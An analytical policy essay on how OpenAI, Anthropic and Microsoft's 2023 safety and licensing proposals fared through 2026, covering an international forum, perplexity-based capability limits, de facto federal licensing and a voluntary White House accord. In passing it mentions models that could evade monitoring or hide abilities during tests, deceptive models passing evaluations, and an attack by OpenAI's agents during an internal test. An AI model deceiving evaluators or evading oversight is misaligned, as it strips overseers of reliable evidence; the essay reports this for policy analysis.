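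On 17 June Altman proposed an international forum to the leaders of the G7. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reported that Chris Lehane of OpenAI described it as a place for "different democratic countries" to try to set standards. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. The G20 set up that board after the 2008 financial crisis. It watches for dangers in the financial system and recommends rules, but it can't force countries to adopt them, which makes it weak but also makes such a body quick to create.

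Two weeks later, Altman described the forum in the Financial Times. The United States would lead it, and it would set standards and analyze risks impartially, and guard against "the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing". SiliconANGLE reported that it would also make AI available to participating countries and companies that followed the rules. Altman named aviation safety, financial standards and the IAEA as models.

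The offer of access fills the gap left in 2023 and brings the plan closer to Eisenhower's bargain. It was also well timed, because Washington had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models just before the G7 met, showing other governments how easily they could lose it. But access is most valuable to countries without frontier models of their own. China has its own developers, and a forum for democracies would exclude it, whereas the Soviet Union was a member of the IAEA from the beginning.

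Brookings Institution analysts wanted the G7 to accept the industry's help only if the resulting agreement was enforceable. Amodei preferred rules like those of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground aircraft. Such a regulator has stronger powers than a forum, but only within one country.

### The Security Council and the American refusal

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, called for a mechanism to make national and international standards fit together, and for common measurements and ways of reporting incidents. One of its headings was "The United States should lead". Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, noted that the US government was tentatively discussing a hotline with China at the time.

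Two days later, Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, France had called the meeting, the council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Altman told the council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. He wanted common standards so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance.

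The condition on training went further than the May post, whose list of powers did not include stopping a training run. It is also very hard to meet, because nobody knows how to show that a new model's chance of causing a catastrophe is below one in a thousand. A strict inspector could therefore refuse almost every training run. Altman did not tell the council who should judge whether a developer had met the condition.

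The day before, President Trump had said in a speech to the UN that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI and that the country was leading China "by a lot". ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), which reported both speeches, added that OpenAI and Anthropic had each released new models in the week since they first called for a slower pace.

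American refusal to take part is a bigger obstacle than any technical problem with counting chips. Most frontier developers are American, so an agency without the United States would have little to inspect. If the agency reported an American company to the Security Council, the United States could veto any response.

The US government has been more willing to make smaller arrangements. Later in September, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China, which is close to what Just Security had recommended in February. A government can learn through a hotline that something has gone wrong abroad, but a hotline gives no one the right to inspect.

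Amodei welcomed the hotline. Anthropic had proposed no international body in *Core Views*, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the industry had to improve its models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) later summed up his plan in three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Democratic governments and industry would then govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

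Asking a rival for cooperation while refusing to sell it chips is the opposite of the IAEA's bargain. But the United States did much the same with the Soviet Union, restricting exports of advanced technology throughout the years they negotiated arms treaties. Amodei still considered a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

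### From a yearly limit to a series of thresholds

With no agency likely soon, OpenAI returned to the other proposal in the May post, an agreement among developers to limit how fast capability grows. OpenAI had no unit for measuring capability in 2023, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it wasn't trained on. The model processes the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a lower number is better. A model with a loss of 0.7, using natural logarithms, has a perplexity of about 2, which is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

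Pachocki argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text in pre-training, and that developers mostly harness it afterwards. He expected more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7, but did not know what they would be. His central proposal is that developers commit to not crossing common limits until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

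In their post of 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

| | May 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the limit | A maximum rate of growth each year | Successive thresholds, with safeguards shown before each |
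| Measure | None | Perplexity, with other measurements |
| Where the limit starts | Not stated | No figure; it should depend on whether people can still monitor models |
| Can it loosen? | Not stated | Yes, as safety methods and human abilities improve |
| Who checks | A new international organization would back the agreement | Not stated |
| Penalty for a breach | Not stated | Not stated |

The new version is better designed because a yearly limit lets capability rise each year even if safety research has made no progress, while a threshold holds everyone back until the safeguards exist. But a threshold doesn't control how fast capability rises between thresholds, so a developer with good enough safeguards could pass several in a year.

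OpenAI has also become vaguer about enforcement. In 2023 it imagined an organization backing the agreement. Constantin points out that the November post leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke it. Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, read OpenAI's two principles as a fancy way of "saying there are no limits". That is too harsh, because the proposal names a measure and a condition, but it doesn't give a number, so companies don't yet have a limit to comply with.

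### Whether perplexity can do the job

The first technical complaint was that a limit on loss per token would be unfair, because companies cut text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim noted that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict the same 100 words equally well, with a total loss of 91, but one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 182. Their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50, so the second model appears much closer to the limit. Dividing by words would give both models 0.91, so the problem is fairly easy to correct, as OpenAI employees quickly replied.

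Perplexity also covers only pre-training, which is harder to correct for. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own graph showed little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. The great improvement in those years came from reasoning models and other post-training, so it would hardly have counted towards a limit on perplexity.

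On 4 December, Anthropic published its own loss curve and a reply by its chief science officer. In the reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's data but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The first is that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before OpenAI's reasoning model o3, even though GPT-4.5 was the weaker model. According to his figures, given in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-4.5 had the lower loss but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general ability, while o3 scored 149.

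Kaplan's second drawback was that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, at almost no cost. The third was that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning instead, which he thought was more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments for that kind of training and had evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The limit could therefore make models more dangerous at a given level of capability.

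Besides loss, Kaplan wanted to track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI was speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear than loss is, but they are harder for two rival companies to measure in the same way. A model that can evade monitoring may also be able to hide that ability in a test.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objected to any limit on the models themselves. He argued that researchers would keep finding better methods while they waited, and that these could all be used at once when the limit rose or somebody stole the methods. This resembles Altman's earlier worry about a compute overhang, except that methods accumulate instead of chips. Stein-Perlman preferred to cap compute, which also slows the research. Davidmanheim would have started by halting all training until everyone had agreed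 on rules.

Compute caps also become less effective as the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls, though a cap on a company's total compute is harder to evade than a threshold for a single training run. A sensible agreement would probably combine several measures, so that a developer that evaded one would still be constrained by another.

Someone must also check each of these measures on unreleased models. Anthropic's December charts included three such models, from August, September and November, and the 机器之心 report describes the November model as clearly more capable than anything the company had released. The closest equivalent to an IAEA inspector for these models is the embedded evaluator that Amodei proposed and Anthropic has begun to work with. Anthropic agreed to this voluntarily, and no treaty requires other companies or countries to let an evaluator in.

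## Whether powerful models should need a licence

A company that invites an outside evaluator can ignore the findings and release its model anyway. If it needed a licence, it would have to satisfy a regulator first. A national government can require licences without waiting for a treaty, and in May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to require them.

### The proposal and the case for it

Altman wanted a new agency to license models above "a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke the licences of developers that broke the rules, according to Pirate Wires' *Sam Altman Suggests AI Licensing Regime In Senate AI Hearing*. The agency could be American or global, as PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported. It would set safety standards, and independent experts would check whether each model met them. One possible test of capability from the hearing,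 according to the law firm Pillsbury, was whether someone could use a model to create new biological agents.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, preferred a system like the Food and Drug Administration's, in which developers would have to prove that a model's benefits outweighed its harms. This is stricter than Altman's plan in one way, because under Altman's plan a safe model could get a licence even if it had no benefits.

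Brad Smith endorsed the idea when he launched the Blueprint nine days later. "AI will require a license", he told his audience in Washington, according to GeekWire.

Microsoft supported licences because it didn't think self-restraint was enough, and it expected licences to affect very few companies. The number of companies developing frontier models is still small. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) names six American ones, and only three of them have a clear lead.

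The best argument for a licence is that a developer would need permission before its model could do harm. Courts can make a company pay only after the damage is done, which would be impossible after human extinction. Lawsuits are possible after lesser damage, but the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1984 that they deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but a developer worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only a tenth of what the precautions would be worth to everyone.

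### What OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about licences

OpenAI published the May post six days after Altman's testimony. The post mentions licences only once, among the "burdensome mechanisms" that OpenAI did not want applied to models below a significant threshold. The international authority it proposed for stronger systems could restrict their deployment, which comes close to licensing, but in 2023 only Microsoft defended Altman's licence in writing.

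Anthropic did not mention licences in Core Views. In June 2023 it sent the US Commerce Department a paper, *Charting a Path to AI Accountability*, that asked for a confidential government register of large training runs and compulsory red teaming by outsiders before release. Microsoft wanted both too. But unlike Microsoft's proposals, Anthropic's would have let the government learn a lot about a dangerous model without giving it the power to block the model. By June 2026 Anthropic was arguing that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

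### Would licences protect the companies that asked for them?

On the day of Smith's speech, GeekWire raised the objection that licences could protect established companies from competition, because few other companies could match Microsoft's nearly 350 AI governance staff in dealing with a licensing agency. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's.

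OpenAI and Microsoft both replied that small developers would be exempt. This is a good answer for startups that build a product on somebody else's model or train a modest model of their own, because they would never deal with the agency.

The exemption is a weaker answer for a company that wants to compete at the frontier, where competition would most threaten OpenAI. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and had a frontier model two years later. A company trying to do the same would be exempt only until it became a serious rival.

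The cost of the paperwork probably wouldn't stop such a company. Altman said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. If a new developer hired 20 people to handle its licence, they would cost $6 million a year at $300,000 each, or 6% of that sum. Microsoft's 350 people dealt with AI across the whole company, so they are a misleading comparison. A newcomer should worry more about who writes the standards. Microsoft promised to share its "specialized knowledge" to help governments decide which models needed a licence and what a developer had to do to get one. If the agency learned its job from the existing developers, it might come to see their way of making a model safe as the only way.

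Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), and their findings partly support this worry. Fifteen of the experts described companies gaining influence by setting the agenda, for example by deciding which risks and remedies people discussed. But the experts mainly feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others. These are the views of well-placed people, and interviews can't measure how much influence the companies had.

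Some people suspect the companies of wanting strict rules to keep competitors out, while others suspect them of wanting no rules. The companies' later lobbying fits the second suspicion much better. If OpenAI had expected a licence to be a valuable barrier against competitors, it would have had a strong reason to keep asking for one.

### Open models

Three days before the hearing, Stability AI, which had published its image generator for anyone to download, wrote to the Senate to defend open models. It argued that they make AI more transparent and give people an alternative to a few large companies. Licensing would burden such models much more than Claude or ChatGPT.

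A regulator can license a closed model provisionally, watch what happens after release and withdraw permission if the model turns out to be dangerous. But developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Nobody could then carry out the monitoring after release that Microsoft wanted, and withdrawing the licence would achieve very little. A careful regulator would have to demand much more evidence before letting a developer publish weights, and might often refuse.

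That seems right if the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The exemption for weaker models would protect most open projects for now, but as open models improved, more of them would cross any fixed threshold. An American agency also couldn't refuse a licence to DeepSeek or Moonshot in China, and Americans could download their weights.

Licensing also raises a legal problem, because American courts are very suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include protections for free speech in case they do. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.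 Congress could create more room with a clear statute, but it couldn't override the First Amendment.

### Thresholds, ignorant regulators and the point of risk

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in a 2024 paper that compute thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is so uncertain and keeps changing. Microsoft had already conceded much of this. But a regulator could use compute only to decide which models to test, and use the test results to decide which ones to refuse a licence. It would still miss a dangerous model that took little compute to train, but that is a weak reason not to test any models.

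The claim that officials don't know enough is more serious. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said two days before the Senate hearing that nobody in government could get AI regulation right, but that the industry could get it roughly right. Senator Richard Durbin also had doubts about his colleagues, telling the Senate Judiciary Committee that when it came to innovation and rapid change, "we're not designed for that".

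A licensing agency doesn't have to know as much as the companies it regulates. Drug regulators, for example, make manufacturers produce the evidence, and need enough expertise to notice when it is bad. But AI developers can't yet say what good evidence would be, since a deceptive model might pass all their tests. More capable officials wouldn't solve that problem. Until someone does, an agency could either refuse every model or license models on evidence that everyone knows is incomplete. Altman and Microsoft did not say which they wanted.

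Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, told the Senate that the government should instead regulate AI "at the point of risk" and license only some of its uses. The same model can be used to write birthday cards or to decide who gets a mortgage, and only the second use can wrongly deny someone a home. This argument is persuasive for discrimination and most fraud. Microsoft agreed that existing law should deal with most applications.

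Montgomery's approach leaves out cases like the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents were taking an internal test, so there was no application, customer or use to license. The attack is also a problem for Smith's proposal, because he wanted the agency to approve a model "before such a model is deployed", and OpenAI hadn't deployed one of the two models involved. A licence would have had to cover development to apply to that model. Elsewhere in the Blueprint, Microsoft did write of a licence "to develop or deploy" a model, and after 2026 covering development looks more important than covering deployment.

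### What the companies lobbied for afterwards

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans. It did not require licences. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. After the legislature amended the bill, Anthropic thought its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill.

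When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, senators asked how his old idea of independent licensing would help the United States win a global race. He answered that requiring the government to approve models in advance would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). Senators also asked about a proposal to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards. Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful", according to a summary quoted in Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. He wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

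A licence is worthless if the regulator can't use it to delay a developer. In 2025 Altman objected to such delays, and so to the central feature of what he had proposed in 2023. He may have had good reasons to change his mind, since Chinese models had improved a great deal. He could instead have argued that the models of 2025 were still below the threshold where licences should begin, which would have been consistent with both his testimony and the May post.

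Brad Smith also testified that day, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-143*. The following month, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were urging the Senate to ban state regulation of AI for ten years. Microsoft could support this and still want a federal licence, since it had asked for a federal regulator in the Blueprint. But Congress had not created one, so the ban would have removed state rules and left nothing comparable in their place. Amodei publicly opposed the ban. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1.

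The argument about OpenAI's sincerity resumed in April 2026, when the company published a 13-page paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age". It proposed public wealth funds and shorter working weeks to help people cope with superintelligence, along with auditing, incident reporting and limits on some government uses of AI. Goldman (2026) collected reactions in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He meant that a company could safely recommend such large political changes because they wouldn't happen by themselves. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, had heard the same ideas at nine Senate forums in 2023 and 2024.

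Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, was among the kinder readers. He found the paper a real improvement and liked several of its concrete suggestions, but he objected to Brockman's political donations. Brockman was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that supports policies friendly to the AI industry. The group was campaigning against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Calvin wrote that he hoped OpenAI would stop "attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing".

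Calvin was not neutral, since he had also accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate Encode during the debate over another California safety bill. But Brockman did make the donations, and they are better evidence of what OpenAI's leaders wanted from legislators than a paper of ideas for discussion. Leicht suggested a fair test, which was whether OpenAI would put its political funding and lobbying skill behind its own proposals.

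### A licence in all but name

President Trump's administration had promised not to hinder the AI industry. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was extremely good at finding ways to hack computers, and within three months the federal government was deciding when companies could release their best models.

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, security agencies were to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, and developers could then ask whether an unreleased model was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government up to 30 days to examine it before sharing it with trusted partners. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* reports that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days. All of this was voluntary, and one clause expressly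 ruled out compulsory licences.

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, the version Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute in New York, called the result a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users and restored them on 1 July.

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the government's request, it limited the model to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. Altman announced this as "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

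People with very different politics described these events in the same way. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published on the legal site Lawfare in October, used "de facto" licensing in its title. Conner had also written the article for the left-leaning Center for American Progress. The description seems fair, because OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's product off the market and can't have felt very free to decline the request.

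Altman and Microsoft had instead asked for a new law and a specialist agency, with safety standards that developers could read before starting work. In 2026 there was no such law, and the administration refused to publish the framework it finished in August. Conner pointed out that outsiders still couldn't tell which models the framework covered or who had access to it. The classified benchmark does measure what a model can do, as Microsoft had hoped a threshold eventually would, but it concentrates on hacking, and developers can't check how close their models are to the threshold.

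Fable's withdrawal also came after its release, when people were already using it, whereas a licence is meant to settle beforehand whether a model can be released. Transformer called the arrangement "the worst version" of licensing, "arbitrary" and "post-hoc", and suspected that the administration was mostly continuing a feud with Anthropic, which had tried to restrict how the military used Claude. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, published in Just Security, presents the order as another case of Trump's preference for governing by executive discretion instead of ordinary rulemaking.

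The danger of that discretion is favoritism. The Center for American Progress imagined the government secretly letting the Republican Party use a new model before an election while refusing the Democrats, or holding back one company's model to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested. It accepted that the action against Mythos might have been justified, and that another president might have done the same. It wanted Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure and a right to challenge them in court. Courts ordinarily have very little power to review decisions under the export control law, so the government can act quickly under it, but this also makes the law risky for everyone else.

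The episode is some evidence against the claim that prior approval would be "disastrous". Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days and GPT-5.6 was on restricted release for 12, and neither company lost its place at the frontier. Companies can survive delays of this length, though two cases in one summer can't show what a permanent agency with a backlog of applications would do. The uncertainty may have bothered companies more than the delays. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" with no clear rules, and PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some people in the industry had begun to miss the kind of regulation that President Biden favored.

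### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess whether the controls worked, and have a committee of each company's board read the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

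Gold (2026) reports in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had the idea for the pledge during a state dinner for the Chinese president and circulated a draft. Stan (2026) adds in *‘This is a start’* that the pledge was one page long and included no penalties or timeline. This is a clear case of the agenda-setting that Wei's experts described, because the head of a company that might have faced regulation wrote the first draft of what the government asked for and made it voluntary.

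Microsoft did not sign the pledge, although Nadella was at the lunch where the others agreed to it. In July 2023, Microsoft had been one of seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that made similar commitments to the Biden White House. Those were also non-binding, and applied only to future models more powerful than the existing ones, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* explained.

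The 2026 version now has deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company has agreed to form a safety team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Each company should also have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same day. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

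| | Licence proposed in 2023 | Federal practice since June 2026 | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | A new law and a new agency | An executive order and export controls | A voluntary pledge |
| Which models | Those above a threshold of capability or compute | Those that a classified benchmark of hacking ability picks out | Those of the six signatories |
| When someone checks | Before release, and in Microsoft's plan during development | Before release, though Fable was already public | No fixed time |
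| Who judges | The agency, with independent experts | Government officials | Auditors whom the companies hire |
| If a model fails | No licence | A limited release or withdrawal | No stated consequence |

Auditing, which the accord includes, is the part of Altman's 2023 proposal that has come closest to happening. Altman wanted auditors to report to an agency that could take away a developer's licence. Under the accord, they report to the company that pays them, and it may release the model whatever they find. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted it was wise to put "so much faith in self-policing" after that summer's hacking incidents.

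The signatories accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. That would make the audits compulsory but wouldn't by itself give anyone the power to block a release. By the autumn, members of Congress had introduced two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The Center for American Progress welcomed them as early attempts to address some of these problems through legislation.

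## What the companies promised and what they did

Until Congress passes a bill of this kind, the public depends largely on the companies' promises. Much of what sounds like a promise in the four texts of 2023 is an opinion or advice to somebody else.

### Beliefs, wishes, intentions and undertakings

| Strength | Example | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | OpenAI in February: "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one" | Nothing, though OpenAI could turn out to be wrong |
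| Wish addressed to others | Microsoft: "the government should define the class of high-risk AI systems" | Nothing, though Microsoft could lobby against its own advice |
| Intention with a condition | Anthropic would "only develop models beyond a certain capability threshold if safety standards can be met" | Building such a model without meeting the standards, once somebody has defined both |
| Definite undertaking | Microsoft, on a federal risk framework: "we will now work over the summer to implement it" | Doing no such work by the autumn of 2023 |

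Very few statements are as definite as the last one, and hardly any have a date. In February, OpenAI dated one promise, saying it would write more about audits "later this year". Its May post gave no dates for anything OpenAI itself would do. Anthropic planned its commitments for "the near future". Microsoft promised the most, including a yearly report, but its promises were also the easiest to keep, since they concerned testing and paperwork and did not limit how powerful a model it could build or sell.

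OpenAI's strongest reassurance doesn't fit in the table. Altman wrote that a nonprofit controlled OpenAI and that investors' returns were capped, and he offered both as reasons to trust the company. Both statements were true when he made them, but neither was a promise to keep those arrangements.

In the next table, "changed" means the company replaced what it had described, and "unverifiable" means outsiders don't have the evidence to judge.

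| Company | What it wrote in 2023 | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Independent audits before releases | Changed |
| OpenAI | More detail about audits in 2023 | Kept |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit governs the company | Changed |
| OpenAI | A cap on investors' returns | Dropped |
| OpenAI | Helping other developers instead of racing them | Dropped |
| OpenAI | A fifth of its compute for superintelligence safety (July 2023) | Unverifiable, but probably not kept |
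| Anthropic | Commitments that outsiders can check | Kept in 2023, changed in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Evaluation by an outside organization | Kept |
| Anthropic | No wish to speed up AI capabilities | Dropped in practice, though it still withholds research |
| Microsoft | Adopting the federal risk framework | Kept, by its own account |
| Microsoft | Independent red teams for high-risk systems | Unverifiable |
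| Microsoft | A transparency report every year | Kept |
| Microsoft | Support for licences | Unverifiable |

### OpenAI's audits

In the February post, OpenAI said it was important that developers like itself "submit to independent audits before releasing new systems", and it promised more detail. It gave that detail on 18 December 2023 in a draft of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for testing models for catastrophic risks. Under the draft, qualified outsiders would audit OpenAI's test results as often as an internal safety group decided, or when the company's leaders or board asked. OpenAI did not commit to an audit before each release.

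Outsiders, including government institutes in the United States and Britain, have tested many of OpenAI's models since then. An audit goes further than a test because it also checks whether the company followed its own rules, which takes time and access to records. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days to do work that had once taken months. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was closer to an audit, but it came after the attack. Under the September accord, OpenAI has until 31 December 2026 to hire an auditor, almost four years after the February post.

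### OpenAI's nonprofit and the cap on returns

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The corporation would have controlled the business, and the nonprofit would have become a rich charity with no control over it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have challenged the plan. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

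OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set out her terms in a statement of no objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum with OpenAI. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model. The Foundation also had to have, within a year, at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board. This was necessary because the two boards had almost the same members when the deal closed, so the directors were mostly supervising themselves.

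The nonprofit's control over OpenAI is partly firmer than before, because the company has now agreed to written safety terms with two states. But Altman had written that the nonprofit could cancel OpenAI's obligations to shareholders if safety required it, and that control is now weaker because a board can't simply cancel ordinary shares.

OpenAI dropped the cap on returns. Suppose the old caps added up to $1 trillion and OpenAI were one day worth $10 trillion. Under the old arrangement, the nonprofit would have been entitled to the other $9 trillion, whereas its 26% stake would be worth $2.6 trillion. If OpenAI were worth only $500 billion, the stake would be worth $130 billion, and the old arrangement might have left the nonprofit with very little. The nonprofit also received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The exchange was good for the nonprofit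 unless OpenAI succeeds on the scale it hopes for, which is the outcome the cap was designed for.

OpenAI's Charter included a promise to help a rival that was close to AGI, under certain conditions. OpenAI had not announced that any competitor met those conditions when Euronews reported in 2026 that the company's new principles left the promise out. Such a promise requires no action while AGI is far away. OpenAI dropped it when several companies thought AGI was near, which is when the promise might have started to matter.

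### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

OpenAI made its most definite safety promise of 2023 on 5 July, a few weeks after the May post. It set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out within four years how to align a superintelligence, and pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over that period.

This pledge specified an amount and a period, but it was smaller than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and none of what it acquired later. If OpenAI could do 1 unit of computing in the first year and tripled its capacity every year, it would do 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 units over four years. A fifth of the original capacity would provide 0.2 units a year, or 0.8 in total, which is 2% of the 40.

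In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to its Superalignment work over four years. It seems not to have done so. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever left too, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI could in principle count other safety work towards the total, but it has not published figures that would let anyone check.

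### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic promised "externally legible commitments" in March 2023 and published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which required stricter safeguards as capabilities became more dangerous. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

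This improved on Core Views because outsiders could now compare the company's conduct with a set of rules, and because Anthropic had agreed to stop building, not just to delay a release. But Anthropic could amend the rules, and has done so eight times. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records the main changes.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Safety levels, with a pause if safeguards fall behind |
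| 2.0 | October 2024 | Full testing every six months instead of three; a case that each model is far from a danger threshold, in place of tests fixed in advance |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New thresholds for weapons and AI research; no more duty to define the next level's tests by the time Anthropic builds models at the current level |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security for the third level no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
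| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite, with public roadmaps and risk reports |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Two revisions of the threshold for automated research; more powers over outside review for the trust that helps oversee the company |

The policy did impose a burden on Anthropic. On 22 May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Version 2.2 of the policy, published eight days earlier, had relaxed a security rule for this level. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came mostly from large numbers of people getting unguarded access to a model, and much less from the few employees who might be able to steal one. That argument is sensible, but the company made the change just before the rule applied to it.

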